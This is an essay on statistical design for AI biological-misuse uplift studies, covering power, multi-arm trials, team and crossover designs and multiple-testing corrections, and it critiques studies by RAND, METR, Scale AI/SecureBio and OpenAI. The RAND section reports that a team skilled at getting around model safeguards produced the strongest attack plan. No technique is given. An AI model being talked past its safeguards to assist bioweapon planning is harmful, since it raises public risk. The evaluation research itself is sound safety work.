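A study too small to prove which tool is better may still be a reasonable guide to which one to examine next. With 50 people per arm, the better tool in this example would have more successes in about 85% of studies, which might be good enough for a tester picking one model for a larger trial. But a study of this size would fail to detect a difference of 10.8 points about 70% of the time, so a company should not use it to claim that its new model adds no uplift over an older one.

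People may also ignore the tool that distinguishes their arm. If only half of the participants given a research agent use it, the average effect halves and the required sample size quadruples, as J-PAL points out for treatments in general. If the tool was expected to add only half as much as the chat model, detecting its effect would then take about sixteen times as many people as comparing the chat model with the control arm. Testers should either make sure people try the tool or not give it a separate arm.

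J-PAL recommends planning for the smallest effect among all the comparisons researchers intend to make, and suggests dropping an arm or limiting comparisons between similar treatments when the budget is too small. This seems right for uplift studies. Two versions of the same model are poor candidates for separate arms, unless the study is meant to measure the difference between them. According to the World Bank's Development Impact blog, four groups of the same size give the most power to detect an interaction, so equal arms are best for testing whether two tools reinforce each other.

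*STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that developers state what an uplift experiment does and doesn't have the power to show. For a study with several arms, this means reporting power separately for each planned comparison. With four AI arms of 30 people each, power would be 60% for comparing an AI arm with the control arm, but only about 22% for comparing two AI arms that differ by half as much. A reader who sees only the 60% will treat "no significant difference" between AI arms as stronger evidence of similarity than it is.

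### Sample sizes when success is rare

These figures assume that 18.8% of people succeed without AI, but only 6.6% did in the Active Site trial. The table gives the number of people needed per arm for 80% power at each base rate, still with a one-sided 5% test.

| True risk ratio | People per arm, 18.8% base rate | People per arm, 6.6% base rate | Expected successes at 6.6% (control arm, AI arm) |
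|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 78 | 5, 15 |
| 2 | 68 | 250 | 17, 33 |
| 1.5 | 250 | 860 | 57, 85 |
| 1.4 | 380 | 1,290 | 85, 119 |

At the lower base rate, detecting a risk ratio of 2 takes about 250 people per arm, and detecting a ratio of 1.4 takes about 1,290. The smaller ratio is realistic, because Hong and colleagues estimated a ratio of about 1.4 for a typical laboratory task when they pooled their results afterwards.

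When success is rare, precision depends mostly on the number of successes. To detect a doubling, a study needs roughly 17 successes in the control arm, which could come from 250 people at a 6.6% success rate or 1,700 people at 1%. Testers can therefore recruit far fewer people by choosing an outcome that more of them achieve, provided it is still informative about the risk.

Extra arms quickly become impractical at these sizes. A study with four AI arms and a control arm would need 1,250 people to detect a doubling in each AI arm, and about 6,450 to detect a ratio of 1.4. The second figure exceeds the size of the largest study, in any field, in Paskov and colleagues' interviews. Each person in the Active Site trial could spend up to 156 hours in the laboratory, so another arm of 250 people with the same limit could add as many as 39,000 laboratory hours.

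### Exact tests and simulation

The power formula assumes that the difference between two success rates follows a bell curve. This assumption is unreliable with only a few successes, because the possible results are too few and too lopsided. Suppose three of 30 people succeed in an AI arm and none of 30 in the control arm. The usual approximate test gives a one-sided p-value of 3.8%, which is significant, but Fisher's exact test gives about 12%.

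Unequal arms, such as an enlarged control arm, can make the approximation worse when successes are rare. In a study with 50 controls and 25 people in an AI arm, where 6.6% of people succeed with or without AI, the approximate test gives a false positive about 6.5% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

Fisher's test keeps the false-positive rate at or below 5% whatever the base rate, but it is often stricter than necessary, which lowers power. With 30 people per arm and a 6.6% success rate in both, its actual false-positive rate is about 0.7%. If AI doubles the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, the approximate formula gives 22% power with 30 people per arm, while Fisher's test has about 8%. Even at the planned rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, switching to Fisher's test lowers the power with four AI arms from 60% to a little under half. With one AI arm and 75 people in each group, power falls only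 from 91% to about 87%, so small arms lose power from the stricter test as well as from the larger standard error.

The penalty is modest for larger samples. Detecting a doubling from 6.6% would take about 280 people per arm with Fisher's test, instead of 250. Researchers can also choose a less conservative exact test, such as Barnard's, which, unlike Fisher's, does not treat the total number of successes as fixed. Either way, they should calculate power for the test they will use.

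Simulation is the most flexible way to do this, and J-PAL recommends it for complex designs and small samples. For a study with several arms, the researchers would

1. choose a true success rate for each arm and generate an imaginary set of participants;
2. run every planned test on the imaginary results, with the same control participants in each comparison;
3. repeat this at least 1,000 times and count how often each test is significant.

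With 1,000 simulated repeats, an estimated power of 60% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, which is precise enough for planning. Researchers can add dropouts, unequal arm sizes or unused tools to the simulation without a new formula.

A simulation's results still depend on the success rates that planners assume, and can also depend on the correlation between success at different tasks. Hong and colleagues arrived at 18.8% by assuming a correlation of 0.40 between success at growing cells and success at producing the virus. Without that correlation, their planned rates for the three tasks imply that only 13% of the internet arm would complete all three. Planners who use a combined outcome should vary the correlation as well as the individual rates, because they rarely have good evidence for the correlation before the study begins.

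## What changes when teams are randomised, or when each person does several tasks?

The calculations so far assume that each person works alone and contributes one result. If researchers assign whole teams to arms, 36 people in 12 teams may provide only 12 independent results. If each person does some tasks with AI and some without, researchers can compare people with themselves and may need far fewer people.

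### Teams and the design effect

Attackers may work in groups, so testers have good reason to study teams. But when researchers randomise teams, all members of a team are in the same arm. If a team includes an excellent biologist, all its members benefit. Researchers therefore have to treat the team as the unit of analysis and measure how much teams vary to judge how big a gap between arms chance could produce.

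Researchers may also score each team member separately instead of scoring one joint plan. Suppose that each of the $m$ members gets a score with variance $\sigma^2$, and that the intraclass correlation (the degree to which teammates' results resemble each other, from 0 to 1) is $\rho$. Adding up the members' variances and the covariances between them gives

$$\text{variance of the team's average} = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\left[1+(m-1)\rho\right]$$

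For $m$ people working alone, the variance would be $\sigma^2/m$. The term in square brackets is called the design effect. A study with a design effect of 2 is as precise as a study of half as many people working alone.

The next table uses the earlier example of 150 people in two arms, with true success rates of 18.8% and 40.4% and a one-sided 5% test, but now the people work in 50 teams of three.

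| Intraclass correlation | Design effect | Equivalent number of people working alone, per arm | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 75 | 91% |
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 54 | 81% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 37 or 38 | 68% |
| 1 | 3.0 | 25 | 53% |

If outcomes within a team have a correlation of 0.5, randomising teams of three reduces power as much as going from one AI arm to three. A study with both teams of three and three AI arms would have only about 44% power.

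Researchers who ignore the teams also get too many false positives. With a correlation of 0.5, the true standard error is 1.41 times the one they calculate from individual scores, and a test with a nominal 5% false-positive rate has a real rate of about 12%.

Planners rarely know the correlation between teammates' results in advance, and a pilot with a handful of teams can't estimate it well. People who share notes for weeks probably end up with very similar results, so planning for a low correlation would be rash.

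### RAND's study of 15 teams

In RAND's 2024 study, Mouton, Lucas and Guest had 45 researchers play attackers in teams of three. The core of the study was 12 teams, which each had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per member to write one attack plan. Four teams used only the internet, four also had a chat model the report calls LLM A, and four had another called LLM B. Both models dated from summer 2023.

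Each of the four scenarios had exactly one team from each of the three arms. The report describes random assignment to scenarios and to arms but doesn't explain how RAND combined the two. If RAND had shuffled the arms among all 12 teams without restriction, this balance would have occurred only about 4% of the time, so RAND presumably randomised within scenarios.

Four biology experts and four security experts scored the plans for feasibility from 1 to 9. RAND then took the square root of the product of the average biology and security scores, which penalises a plan that is strong in one respect and very weak in the other.

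| Scenario | Internet only | LLM A | LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average than the four without one (p = 0.64). LLM A teams scored 0.12 points higher than the internet teams (p = 0.87), and LLM B teams scored 0.56 points lower (p = 0.25). Based on chat logs and interviews, LLM A appeared to refuse many detailed questions, while LLM B appeared to answer more freely but slow its users down.

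Three more teams worked on scenario 3, all with a model. Two had relevant operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. The one with LLM A scored 2.12 and the one with LLM B scored 1.25, the third-lowest and lowest scores in the study. RAND added the last team after the others had struggled to get useful help from the models. Its members were skilled at getting around safeguards, and it scored 5.24 with LLM B, the highest score of all 15 teams. Mouton and colleagues concluded that who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had a model.

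That conclusion is plausible, but the added teams probably make it look stronger than it is. RAND chose them because they were unusual. The top-scoring team also started and finished later than the others, and only four experts scored its plan, without the formal discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. RAND attributed the team's success mostly to careful reading of the academic literature. And because none of the added teams worked without a model, their results can't show whether AI helps inexperienced people more than experienced ones.

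The 12 core teams are better evidence. In an analysis of variance of their published scores, the scenario explains about half of the variation and the arm explains 13%, which is about what chance alone would produce. The other nearly 40% comes from differences between teams that neither scenario nor arm explains.

Mouton and colleagues say that their study could have detected a difference of about 1.0 point, and that detecting 0.22 would take a sample ten times as large. Both claims look optimistic. The published scores imply a standard error of about 0.46 points, so 1.0 is roughly the smallest *observed* difference that would have been significant. If the *true* difference were 1.0, about half of such studies would not find a significant difference. The minimum detectable effect at 80% power was about 1.4 points, or 40% of the internet teams' average score. Detecting a true difference of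 0.22 would have taken about 33 times as many teams, or roughly 400.

### The smallest p-value that a few teams can give

With so few teams, some designs can't produce a significant result however well the AI works. In a permutation test, for example, researchers list every way random assignment could have divided the same teams between two arms, and calculate the difference between the arms for each. The p-value is the share of those divisions that give a difference at least as large as the observed difference. Since the actual division is always one of them, the p-value can't be lower than one divided by the number of possible divisions.

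Suppose researchers divide 12 teams into three arms of four and compare one AI arm with the control arm. There are 70 ways to split these eight teams into two groups of four, so the lowest possible one-sided p-value is 1/70, or 1.4%. This minimum rises to 1/20 with four arms of three teams, and to 1/6 with six arms of two.

The lowest possible p-value is higher if researchers randomised within scenarios, with one team from each arm in every scenario. Randomisation then determines only which of the two teams in each scenario gets AI. With four scenarios there are $2^4 = 16$ possible assignments, so the lowest p-value is 1/16.

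| 12 teams split into | Lowest one-sided p-value, randomised across all teams | Lowest one-sided p-value, randomised within scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 3 arms of 4 | 1/70 (1.4%) | 1/16 (6.3%) |
| 4 arms of 3 | 1/20 (5%) | 1/8 (12.5%) |
| 6 arms of 2 | 1/6 (17%) | 1/4 (25%) |

If RAND did randomise within scenarios, a permutation test could not have shown a significant benefit of LLM A at the 5% level, even if the LLM A team had won by a wide margin in all four scenarios. Pooling the two models helps, because any of the three teams in each scenario could then have been the internet-only team. That gives $3^4 = 81$ possible assignments and a lowest possible p-value of 1.2%.

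RAND used t-tests, which have no such limit because they assume that scores follow a bell curve. Four teams per arm are too few to check that assumption properly. The published t-values also match a calculation that ignores differences between scenarios. Allowing for those differences cuts the unexplained variance in the 12 scores by about a third.

Randomising within scenarios is therefore still a good idea if there are enough scenarios. A fifth scenario, with one more team in each arm, would lower the limit from 1/16 to 1/32, which is below 5%.

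A design that can reach significance may still have very little power. With four teams per arm, a one-sided t-test has 80% power only if AI raises the average by about two standard deviations of team scores. With three teams per arm, the effect has to be about 2.5 standard deviations, and with two, about 4. An effect that large would be obvious without a trial. Twelve teams are enough for two arms, or perhaps three if the researchers expect a huge effect.

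### When each person works under several conditions

In a crossover design, each person does one task with AI and a similar task without it, in random order. The researchers compare each person with themselves, so differences in ability between people largely cancel out.

Suppose each result has variance $\sigma^2$ and the correlation between one person's two results is $\rho$. With $n$ people, the average difference has variance $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)/n$. In an ordinary trial with $N$ people in two equal arms, the variance is $4\sigma^2/N$. The two designs are equally precise when

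$$\frac{n}{N} = \frac{1-\rho}{2}$$

If each person's two results are uncorrelated, a crossover needs half as many people as a parallel-group design, because each person provides two results. At a correlation of 0.5 it needs a quarter as many, and at 0.8 it needs a tenth.

Having each person do two tasks reduces the number of people needed more than it reduces the total number of tasks. At a correlation of 0.5, the study needs a quarter as many people but half as many tasks. This difference matters when one task takes weeks of laboratory time.

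Crossovers are even more attractive when a study has many arms. If everyone works under every condition, adding a condition takes more of each participant's time but doesn't leave fewer people for each comparison. The earlier example needed 375 people for four AI arms and a control arm. At a correlation of 0.5, about 38 people doing five tasks each would give roughly the same precision. But if each task took eight weeks, as in the Active Site trial, every participant would have to stay in the study for 40 weeks.

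The main problem is that people remember what they have learned. Practice makes later tasks easier, and fatigue or boredom makes them harder. If half the participants start with AI and half without, these effects roughly cancel between the two conditions.

Having half the participants use AI first and half use it second doesn't cancel the carry-over of AI advice. Suppose 20% of people succeed without AI and 40% with it, but people who have already used AI succeed 30% of the time when they later work without it, because they remember its explanations. Half of the control results come from these people, so the average control success rate is 25% and the estimated uplift is 15 percentage points instead of 20. Drug trials can leave a gap between treatments until the first drug has worn off, but a gap won't make people forget what they learned from the AI, such as how to fix a failed experiment.

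Researchers can avoid carry-over by analysing only each person's first task, but that loses most of the design's benefit. It is better to choose tasks that draw on different knowledge, and to rotate them between conditions so that the easy ones don't all fall in the AI condition. Carry-over is likely to be worst on long practical projects, where the most valuable advice is often about general technique, so a crossover seems a poor choice for studying how people learn to work in a laboratory. It seems a good choice for short, separate questions.

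With more than two conditions, random orders can leave a small study badly unbalanced. Each condition should appear equally often in each position, which takes only as many orders as there are conditions. A stricter arrangement, called a Williams design, also makes each condition come directly after every other condition equally often. If A is internet only and B, C and D are AI tools, four orders are enough:

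- A, B, D, C
- B, C, A, D
- C, D, B, A
- D, A, C, B

An odd number of conditions generally requires twice as many orders as conditions, so three conditions take six orders and five take ten. Researchers should recruit in multiples of the number of orders. A Williams design stops one tool from always benefiting from the tool before it, and lets researchers estimate carry-over from one task to the next. It doesn't remove carry-over, and three of the four orders above put at least one AI tool before the internet-only task.

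### The Scale AI and SecureBio study

Zhang and colleagues had ten people without science backgrounds answer written biology questions over two months, alternating between internet only and internet plus AI. Another 47 people with science and programming backgrounds each worked in one condition, typically on a single long task.

Overall, Zhang and colleagues report that people with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The 4.16 is probably an odds ratio, because they label the interval as one for an odds ratio and that fits their adjusted accuracy figures of about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it. The ratio of success rates would be about 3.5, which is still large and much bigger than any effect in the laboratory trials.

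The AI group did better on seven of the eight sets of tasks. On a test of practical virology, average scores were 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it. On a test about working with human pathogens, they were 10.4% and 41.3%. The exception was a virology design task lasting up to 13 hours, on which the control group scored 58.2% and the AI group 53.4%. Both groups received a key research paper for that task, which may have reduced the benefit of AI. But only 15 people did the task, so the result is compatible with a sizeable effect in either direction.

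The ten people who alternated provided most of the answers. According to the study's task list, one or two people answered each of 206 written questions, giving about 390 answers, or nearly 40 per person. That is enough for a good estimate of how much AI helped these ten, but the estimate is much less precise for novices in general, because some people get more out of AI than others. If uplift varies between people with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the standard error for the average novice can't fall below $15/\sqrt{10}$, or 4.7 points, however many questions each person answers. With only ten people, the 95% interval would extend at least 11 points either side of the estimate.

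The alternation was also not random. Participants chose tasks from a spreadsheet and switched condition each time, so they could predict whether they would have AI for the next one. The researchers limited this choice by directing people to whichever test had the fewest completed answers, but tossing a coin for each question would have been safer and just as easy. Carry-over probably made the uplift look smaller, because people who had learned some biology from a model could use that knowledge on later control questions. Neither problem seems likely to account for a threefold difference, though either could matter in a study designed to detect a modest one.

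The result applies to the whole bundle of models and tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro handled about a third of all messages, and people used the research agent on 37.5% of AI tasks. The study could have compared several bundles without recruiting more people by rotating the same ten through each bundle.

### METR's developer trials

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, randomised individual tasks instead of people in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen experienced developers listed real work they wanted to do on their own software projects, and a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI for each task. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

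Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%.

METR's study was possible with 16 developers because it randomised by task. Had METR randomised the developers instead, each would have contributed about 15 tasks to a single condition. With an intraclass correlation of 0.2, the design effect would have been about 3.9, so the 246 tasks would have been equivalent to about 63 independent ones.

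The researchers also looked for signs of learning. The slowdown was similar when they excluded up to the first eight AI tasks each developer did. Developers with up to 50 hours of experience with Cursor, the main AI tool, showed no clear improvement. The one developer with more than 50 hours appeared to be about 25% faster with AI, but a second developer later said he had misreported his experience and also had more than 50 hours. With his tasks included, the estimated speedup for this group was about zero. Even a trial with hundreds of tasks can have only one or two people in a subgroup of interest.

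In August 2025, METR (2026) began a larger follow-up with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because people had become unwilling to work without AI. Some developers refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks where AI was not allowed. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made these problems worse.

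The missing developers and tasks were probably the ones for which AI helped most, so METR thinks the estimates understate the benefit. Collecting more tasks can't correct this bias. The interval for the new developers was narrower than the first trial's (24 points wide instead of 37), but the estimate was less trustworthy. Timing the tasks was also a problem because some developers worked on something else while an AI agent ran.

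METR considered randomising developers instead of tasks, which would stop people from holding back particular tasks. But this design would have less power, and even more people might refuse to take part if they risked losing AI for the whole study. METR's other options include shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, and fixed tasks chosen by the researchers. Misuse studies usually set the tasks already, so participants can't hold any back, but these studies still need people who will try hard in the control condition.

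Surveys are cheaper than trials and need no control group. In May, METR (2026) published a survey in which respondents estimated that, as of March 2026, AI had doubled the value of their work. METR doubts that the true figure is so high, and its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. Self-reports are a poor substitute for measured performance, since developers in that trial were wrong about the direction of the effect.

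### Adjusting for baseline skill

Before each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, developers in METR's study forecast how long it would take without AI. By chance, the tasks that allowed AI had somewhat longer forecasts. A simple comparison of average times showed a 34% slowdown. Becker and colleagues got their main estimate of 19% from a regression that compared tasks with similar forecasts.

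Adjustment of this kind also increases power, because it removes variation that the researchers could have predicted. If a baseline measure has a correlation of $r$ with the outcome, adjusting for it multiplies the variance of the estimated uplift by about $1-r^2$. A correlation of 0.5 therefore reduces the number of participants needed by about a quarter, and a correlation of 0.7 reduces it by about half. METR's forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so adjusting for them increased power roughly as much as adding 56% more tasks would have.

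In a misuse study, the obvious baseline is a short practical test or a biology quiz that everyone takes without AI before being assigned to an arm. At a correlation of 0.5, a crossover would reduce the number of participants needed by three quarters, and a baseline test would reduce it by only one quarter. But the baseline test has no carry-over, because nobody has used the AI yet, and it works with any number of arms.

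Adjusting for a baseline test helps much less when the outcome is pass or fail and few people pass. Suppose the baseline test has a correlation of 0.5 with people's underlying performance, but the study records only whether they pass. If 18.8% pass, the correlation with the recorded result is about 0.35, and adjustment reduces the number of participants needed by about 12%. If 6.6% pass, the correlation is about 0.26 and the reduction is about 7%. Most people with average or poor baseline scores fail, so the score can't explain much of the difference between them. Recording a graded score or the time taken, as well as whether people succeeded, lets researchers gain more power from a baseline test.

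For team studies, the researchers could adjust for the average baseline score of each team's members. But with 12 teams, a regression has little data left over for estimating the effect of baseline skill. It would be simpler to make the teams similar from the start by spreading strong and weak members evenly across them. Mouton and colleagues suggest standardising teams' skills for the same reason.

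Researchers need to choose the baseline measure before they see the results. Otherwise, they could try several and keep the one that gives the answer they like. They also need to measure it before assignment, because adjusting for something the AI can change, such as confidence halfway through the task, could remove part of the uplift they are trying to measure.

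## Which comparisons should come first, and how strictly should each be tested?

A study with 150 participants can support one or two well-powered comparisons, but four tools and a control arm make ten possible pairs. Researchers therefore have to rank the comparisons by the decisions that depend on them. The table lists the main comparisons and the total number of participants each would need for 80% power with a one-sided 5% test. It assumes that a bundle of AI tools raises success from 18.8% to 40.4%, as in the earlier examples, and that the effects in the other rows are half as large.

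| Comparison | Decision it serves | Success rates | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest realistic bundle against no AI | Does AI create a danger on this task at all? | 18.8% and 40.4% | 104 |
| Existing tools plus a new model against existing tools alone | Should the developer release the model, and with what safeguards? | 40.4% and 51.2% | 520 |
| One tool against another | Which tool deserves restrictions or further study? | 29.6% and 40.4% | 480 |
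| Two tools together against the sum of their separate effects | Do safeguards have to take account of combinations? | 18.8% with neither, 40.4% with either, 72.8% with both | 1,760 |

The bundle comparison should usually come first. It needs the fewest people, and if novices with the best available tools gain little, there is not much point in finding out which tool helped.

Safety, as well as cost, can be a reason to recruit fewer participants. In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), the researchers say they kept their sample small partly because every new group of participants learns more about biological threats.

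### One bundle or one model?

The Active Site trial and the study by Zhang and colleagues both tested a bundle, which is closer than a single model to what an adversary would use.

In an essay for METR, Luca Righetti, one of the Active Site trial's two senior authors, argues that running a trial for every release is infeasible and that testing several models together is more efficient. He writes that developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, while a rigorous trial takes many weeks, and that setting up the Active Site trial took four people more than a year. He proposes large trials perhaps twice a year, with benchmarks (automated tests of the model alone) for each release in between.

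The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. Righetti says that most of the cost was fixed and that giving participants another model is straightforward once they have been recruited. That is true if the new model is added to a bundle, but not if it is tested in a separate arm.

Developers and regulators have good reason to want single-model trials instead. A company controls only its own model, and a trial of everyone's models together can't show whether that model needs stronger safeguards. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's single-model trials contributed to the stricter safety level it chose for Claude Opus 4.

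But testing each new model against existing tools can miss a large increase that builds up in small steps. Suppose four successive releases each add 5 percentage points, taking the success rate from 20% to 40%. A trial with 75 people per arm has less than 20% power to detect any one of those steps, so four such trials could easily detect none of them. A trial of the same size comparing all the tools with no AI would have 86% power to detect the full 20-point increase.

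Righetti acknowledges that his proposal works only if developers can tighten safeguards after a trial finds a problem. A company that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make the model work) can't take them back. Before such a release, a sensible compromise is to add the new model to the bundle and compare that bundle with no AI. The trial wouldn't isolate the model's contribution, but it would measure what people could do once they had it.

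### Two tools in a two-by-two design

If researchers do want to separate two tools, they can assign equal numbers of people to neither tool, the chat model, the research agent, or both. Let $\mu_{00}$, $\mu_{10}$, $\mu_{01}$ and $\mu_{11}$ be the true averages in those four groups. The chat model's main effect is its average effect with and without the agent:

$$\frac{(\mu_{11}-\mu_{01})+(\mu_{10}-\mu_{00})}{2}$$

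Every participant contributes to this estimate, because half have the chat model and half don't. If each result has variance $\sigma^2$ and the study has $N$ people, the variance of the estimate is $4\sigma^2/N$, the same as in a two-arm trial of $N$ people. The agent's main effect can be estimated from the same people, without recruiting more.

The interaction is the difference between those two effects:

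$$(\mu_{11}-\mu_{01})-(\mu_{10}-\mu_{00})$$

The variance of the interaction estimate is $16\sigma^2/N$, four times that of a main effect. Detecting an interaction as large as the main effect therefore takes four times as many people, and detecting an interaction half that size takes sixteen times as many. If 150 people are enough for the main effect, the two interactions need 600 and 2,400. This assumes equal groups, the same variance in each, and the same significance level and power for every test.

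Interactions are usually smaller than main effects, so sixteen is often the more realistic multiple. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* singles out interactions as needing particular care about power.

The power of a two-by-two design to detect main effects depends on how the tools combine. If each tool adds 21.6 points whether or not people have the other, 62% succeed with both, and a study of 150 people has 88% power for each main effect. Splitting the same people between a control arm and one arm for each tool would give 79% power for each tool. If each tool is useless without the other, 18.8% succeed with neither tool or just one, and 40.4% succeed with both. Each main effect is then only 10.8 points, and its power falls to a little under 50%. Splitting the 150 people between an arm with both tools and an arm with neither would give 91% power.

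Whether an interaction exists can also depend on the scale. If 10% of people succeed with neither tool, 20% with either one alone and 40% with both, then on the difference scale the tools together add 10 points more than the sum of their separate effects. On the ratio scale there is no interaction, because each tool doubles the success rate whether or not people have the other. For misuse, the difference scale is probably better, because it tracks how many more people become capable. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the data.

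### Correcting for several tests

If four useless tools are each tested at the 5% level in independent trials, the probability of at least one false positive (the familywise error rate) is 18.5%. If one study tests all four against a shared control arm, with equal-sized arms, the probability is about 14%, because the false positives tend to occur together.

The simplest correction is Bonferroni's, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. The probability that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their probabilities, so four tests at 1.25% each keep the familywise error rate at or below 5%. The next table shows how much power the correction loses when 150 people are divided equally among the arms and every AI tool raises success from 18.8% to 40.4%.

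| AI arms | Level for each test with Bonferroni | Power with Bonferroni | Power with Dunnett |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 91% | 91% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 68% | 70% |
| 3 | 1.67% | 49% | 52% |
| 4 | 1.25% | 36% | 39% |
| 5 | 1% | 27% | 30% |

With four AI arms, a Bonferroni correction lowers the power of each comparison from 60% to 36%. Restoring 91% power would take about 540 people with the correction, compared with 375 without it.

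Dunnett's test, from the 1955 paper on comparing several treatments with one control, is slightly more powerful than the Bonferroni correction. Bonferroni is valid however the tests are related, so it is stricter than necessary when they share a control arm. Dunnett's test uses the known correlation between the comparisons to calculate the exact threshold. With four AI arms of the same size as the control arm, each one-sided p-value has to be below about 1.5%, instead of 1.25% with Bonferroni.

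Holm's method improves on Bonferroni without any assumption about how the tests are correlated. Researchers sort the p-values from smallest to largest. With four tests, they compare the smallest with 5%/4, the next with 5%/3, then 5%/2 and finally 5%, and stop at the first p-value above its threshold. Every result that is significant under Bonferroni is also significant under Holm, and sometimes others are too. Both methods place the same limit on the familywise error rate, so researchers have little reason to use plain Bonferroni for the tests themselves.

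In fixed-sequence testing, researchers rank the comparisons by priority before seeing any data. They test the first at the full 5% level and move on to the next, also at 5%, only if the result is significant. Otherwise they stop and make no formal claims about the rest. The familywise error rate stays at 5% because the first useless tool they test has a 95% chance of giving a nonsignificant result, which ends the sequence before any false positive occurs.

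The choice of method can change which tools a study reports as effective. Suppose a study compares four tools with a shared control arm and gets these one-sided p-values:

| Tool | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Dunnett | Fixed sequence, A to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.030 | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant | Significant |
| B | 0.004 | Significant | Significant | Significant | Significant |
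| C | 0.200 | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| D | 0.014 | Not significant | Significant | Significant | Not tested |

The evidence for tool D is much stronger than the evidence for tool A, but tool D is not formally tested under the fixed sequence because tool C came before it and failed its test. This is the drawback of using the fixed sequence to test tool A at the full 5%.

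With four equally effective tools and 30 people per arm, a fixed sequence has 60% power for the first tool tested, then 41%, 31% and 25% for the next three. Bonferroni gives 36% for each. A fixed sequence is better if one or two comparisons matter much more than the others, and worse if researchers can't predict which tool will work. The first comparison should also have high power, because if it isn't significant, none of the later ones can be tested. Comparing the bundle with no AI suits that position well.

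### The dispute over OpenAI's study

The choice of correction caused a public argument over OpenAI's 2024 study. On a ten-point accuracy scale, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than experts with only the internet. The same difference among students was 0.25 points. OpenAI reported that none of the differences was statistically significant and that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift".

OpenAI ran one-sided t-tests on five measures for each of five tasks in both groups, which makes 50 tests, and applied a Bonferroni correction. If the correction covered all 50, each p-value had to be below 0.1%. With 25 people per arm, an effect that a single test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time would be detected only about 25% of the time at this stricter threshold. The correction was also stricter than necessary, because the same people produced all the results in each group and some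 measures, such as accuracy and completeness, overlap.

OpenAI conceded in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if the company had assessed only total accuracy and so made no correction. Walsh (2024) later wrote that the results would have been significant without the correction, but the footnote covers only total accuracy. The results for completeness or any single task might still not have been significant.

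Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, argued that OpenAI had used the wrong test. In his view, the Bonferroni correction guards against researchers who try many comparisons without a clear hypothesis and report whichever one works. He thought OpenAI's study needed no correction because it had one obvious question, whether a language model makes people more accurate. He called for a larger group of experts and one preregistered test, which researchers publicly commit to before they collect data.

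Marcus is right that if OpenAI had named total accuracy as its main outcome in advance, one test at 5% would have been appropriate, or two at 2.5%, one for experts and one for students. But even if total accuracy was the obvious question, as he claims, OpenAI may not have chosen it beforehand. Its report gives five measures and doesn't name one as primary. Choosing total accuracy after seeing the results would be the kind of selection that corrections are meant to prevent, even though most people would have picked the same measure.

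Some of his supporting evidence is weaker than it looks. He points out that on each of the five tasks, more experts scored at least 8 with GPT-4 than without it, and compares this to five coin flips all coming up tails, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 50 experts did every task, so the five results aren't independent. If the GPT-4 group happened to include abler people, it would tend to do better on all five. He also notes that four of 25 experts with GPT-4 succeeded on one task, against one of 25 without it. Fisher's exact test gives a one-sided p-value of 17% for that comparison, without adjusting for the fact that he picked it out of several.

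OpenAI itself was uneasy about relying on statistical significance. It wrote that standard methods aim to minimise false positives, while for risks from AI models false negatives may be much more harmful. It interpreted its results as a sign that GPT-4 without safeguards may help experts find information. That reading fits the data better than "no effect" or the "massively significant" result that a colleague of Marcus's expected from a combined analysis.

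The Active Site researchers, Hong and colleagues, took the opposite approach to secondary outcomes. They made no correction across the four individual tasks, reasoning that each reflects a distinct laboratory skill. The strongest result was for growing cells, with a one-sided p-value of 0.059 among all participants and 0.025 among those who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. A Bonferroni correction would have required 0.0125, but they still write that AI access improved performance on this task. The claim is plausible because the AI arm also succeeded about six days earlier (p = 0.02), but it is better treated as a hypothesis to test in the next trial.

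### Do arms that share a control need correction at all?

Medical statisticians disagree about whether to correct for testing several treatments in one trial. One argument against correcting is that if four companies ran separate trials, nobody would ask each of them to use a stricter threshold because of the others, so the threshold should not change when the same four treatments share a control arm to save participants. Molloy, White and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplicity adjustments in parallel-group multi-arm trials sharing a control group*, argue that trials of distinct treatments should not have to correct. *Correcting for multiple-testing in multi-arm trials* reports that some regulators require correction.

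A shared control arm makes multiple false positives in the same study more likely. If four tools are useless and researchers test each at 5%, they can expect 0.2 false positives on average, whether or not the tools share a control. But a control group that performs poorly by chance can make every tool look good, so the probability of two or more false positives is about 4% with a shared control arm, compared with 1.4% for four separate trials.

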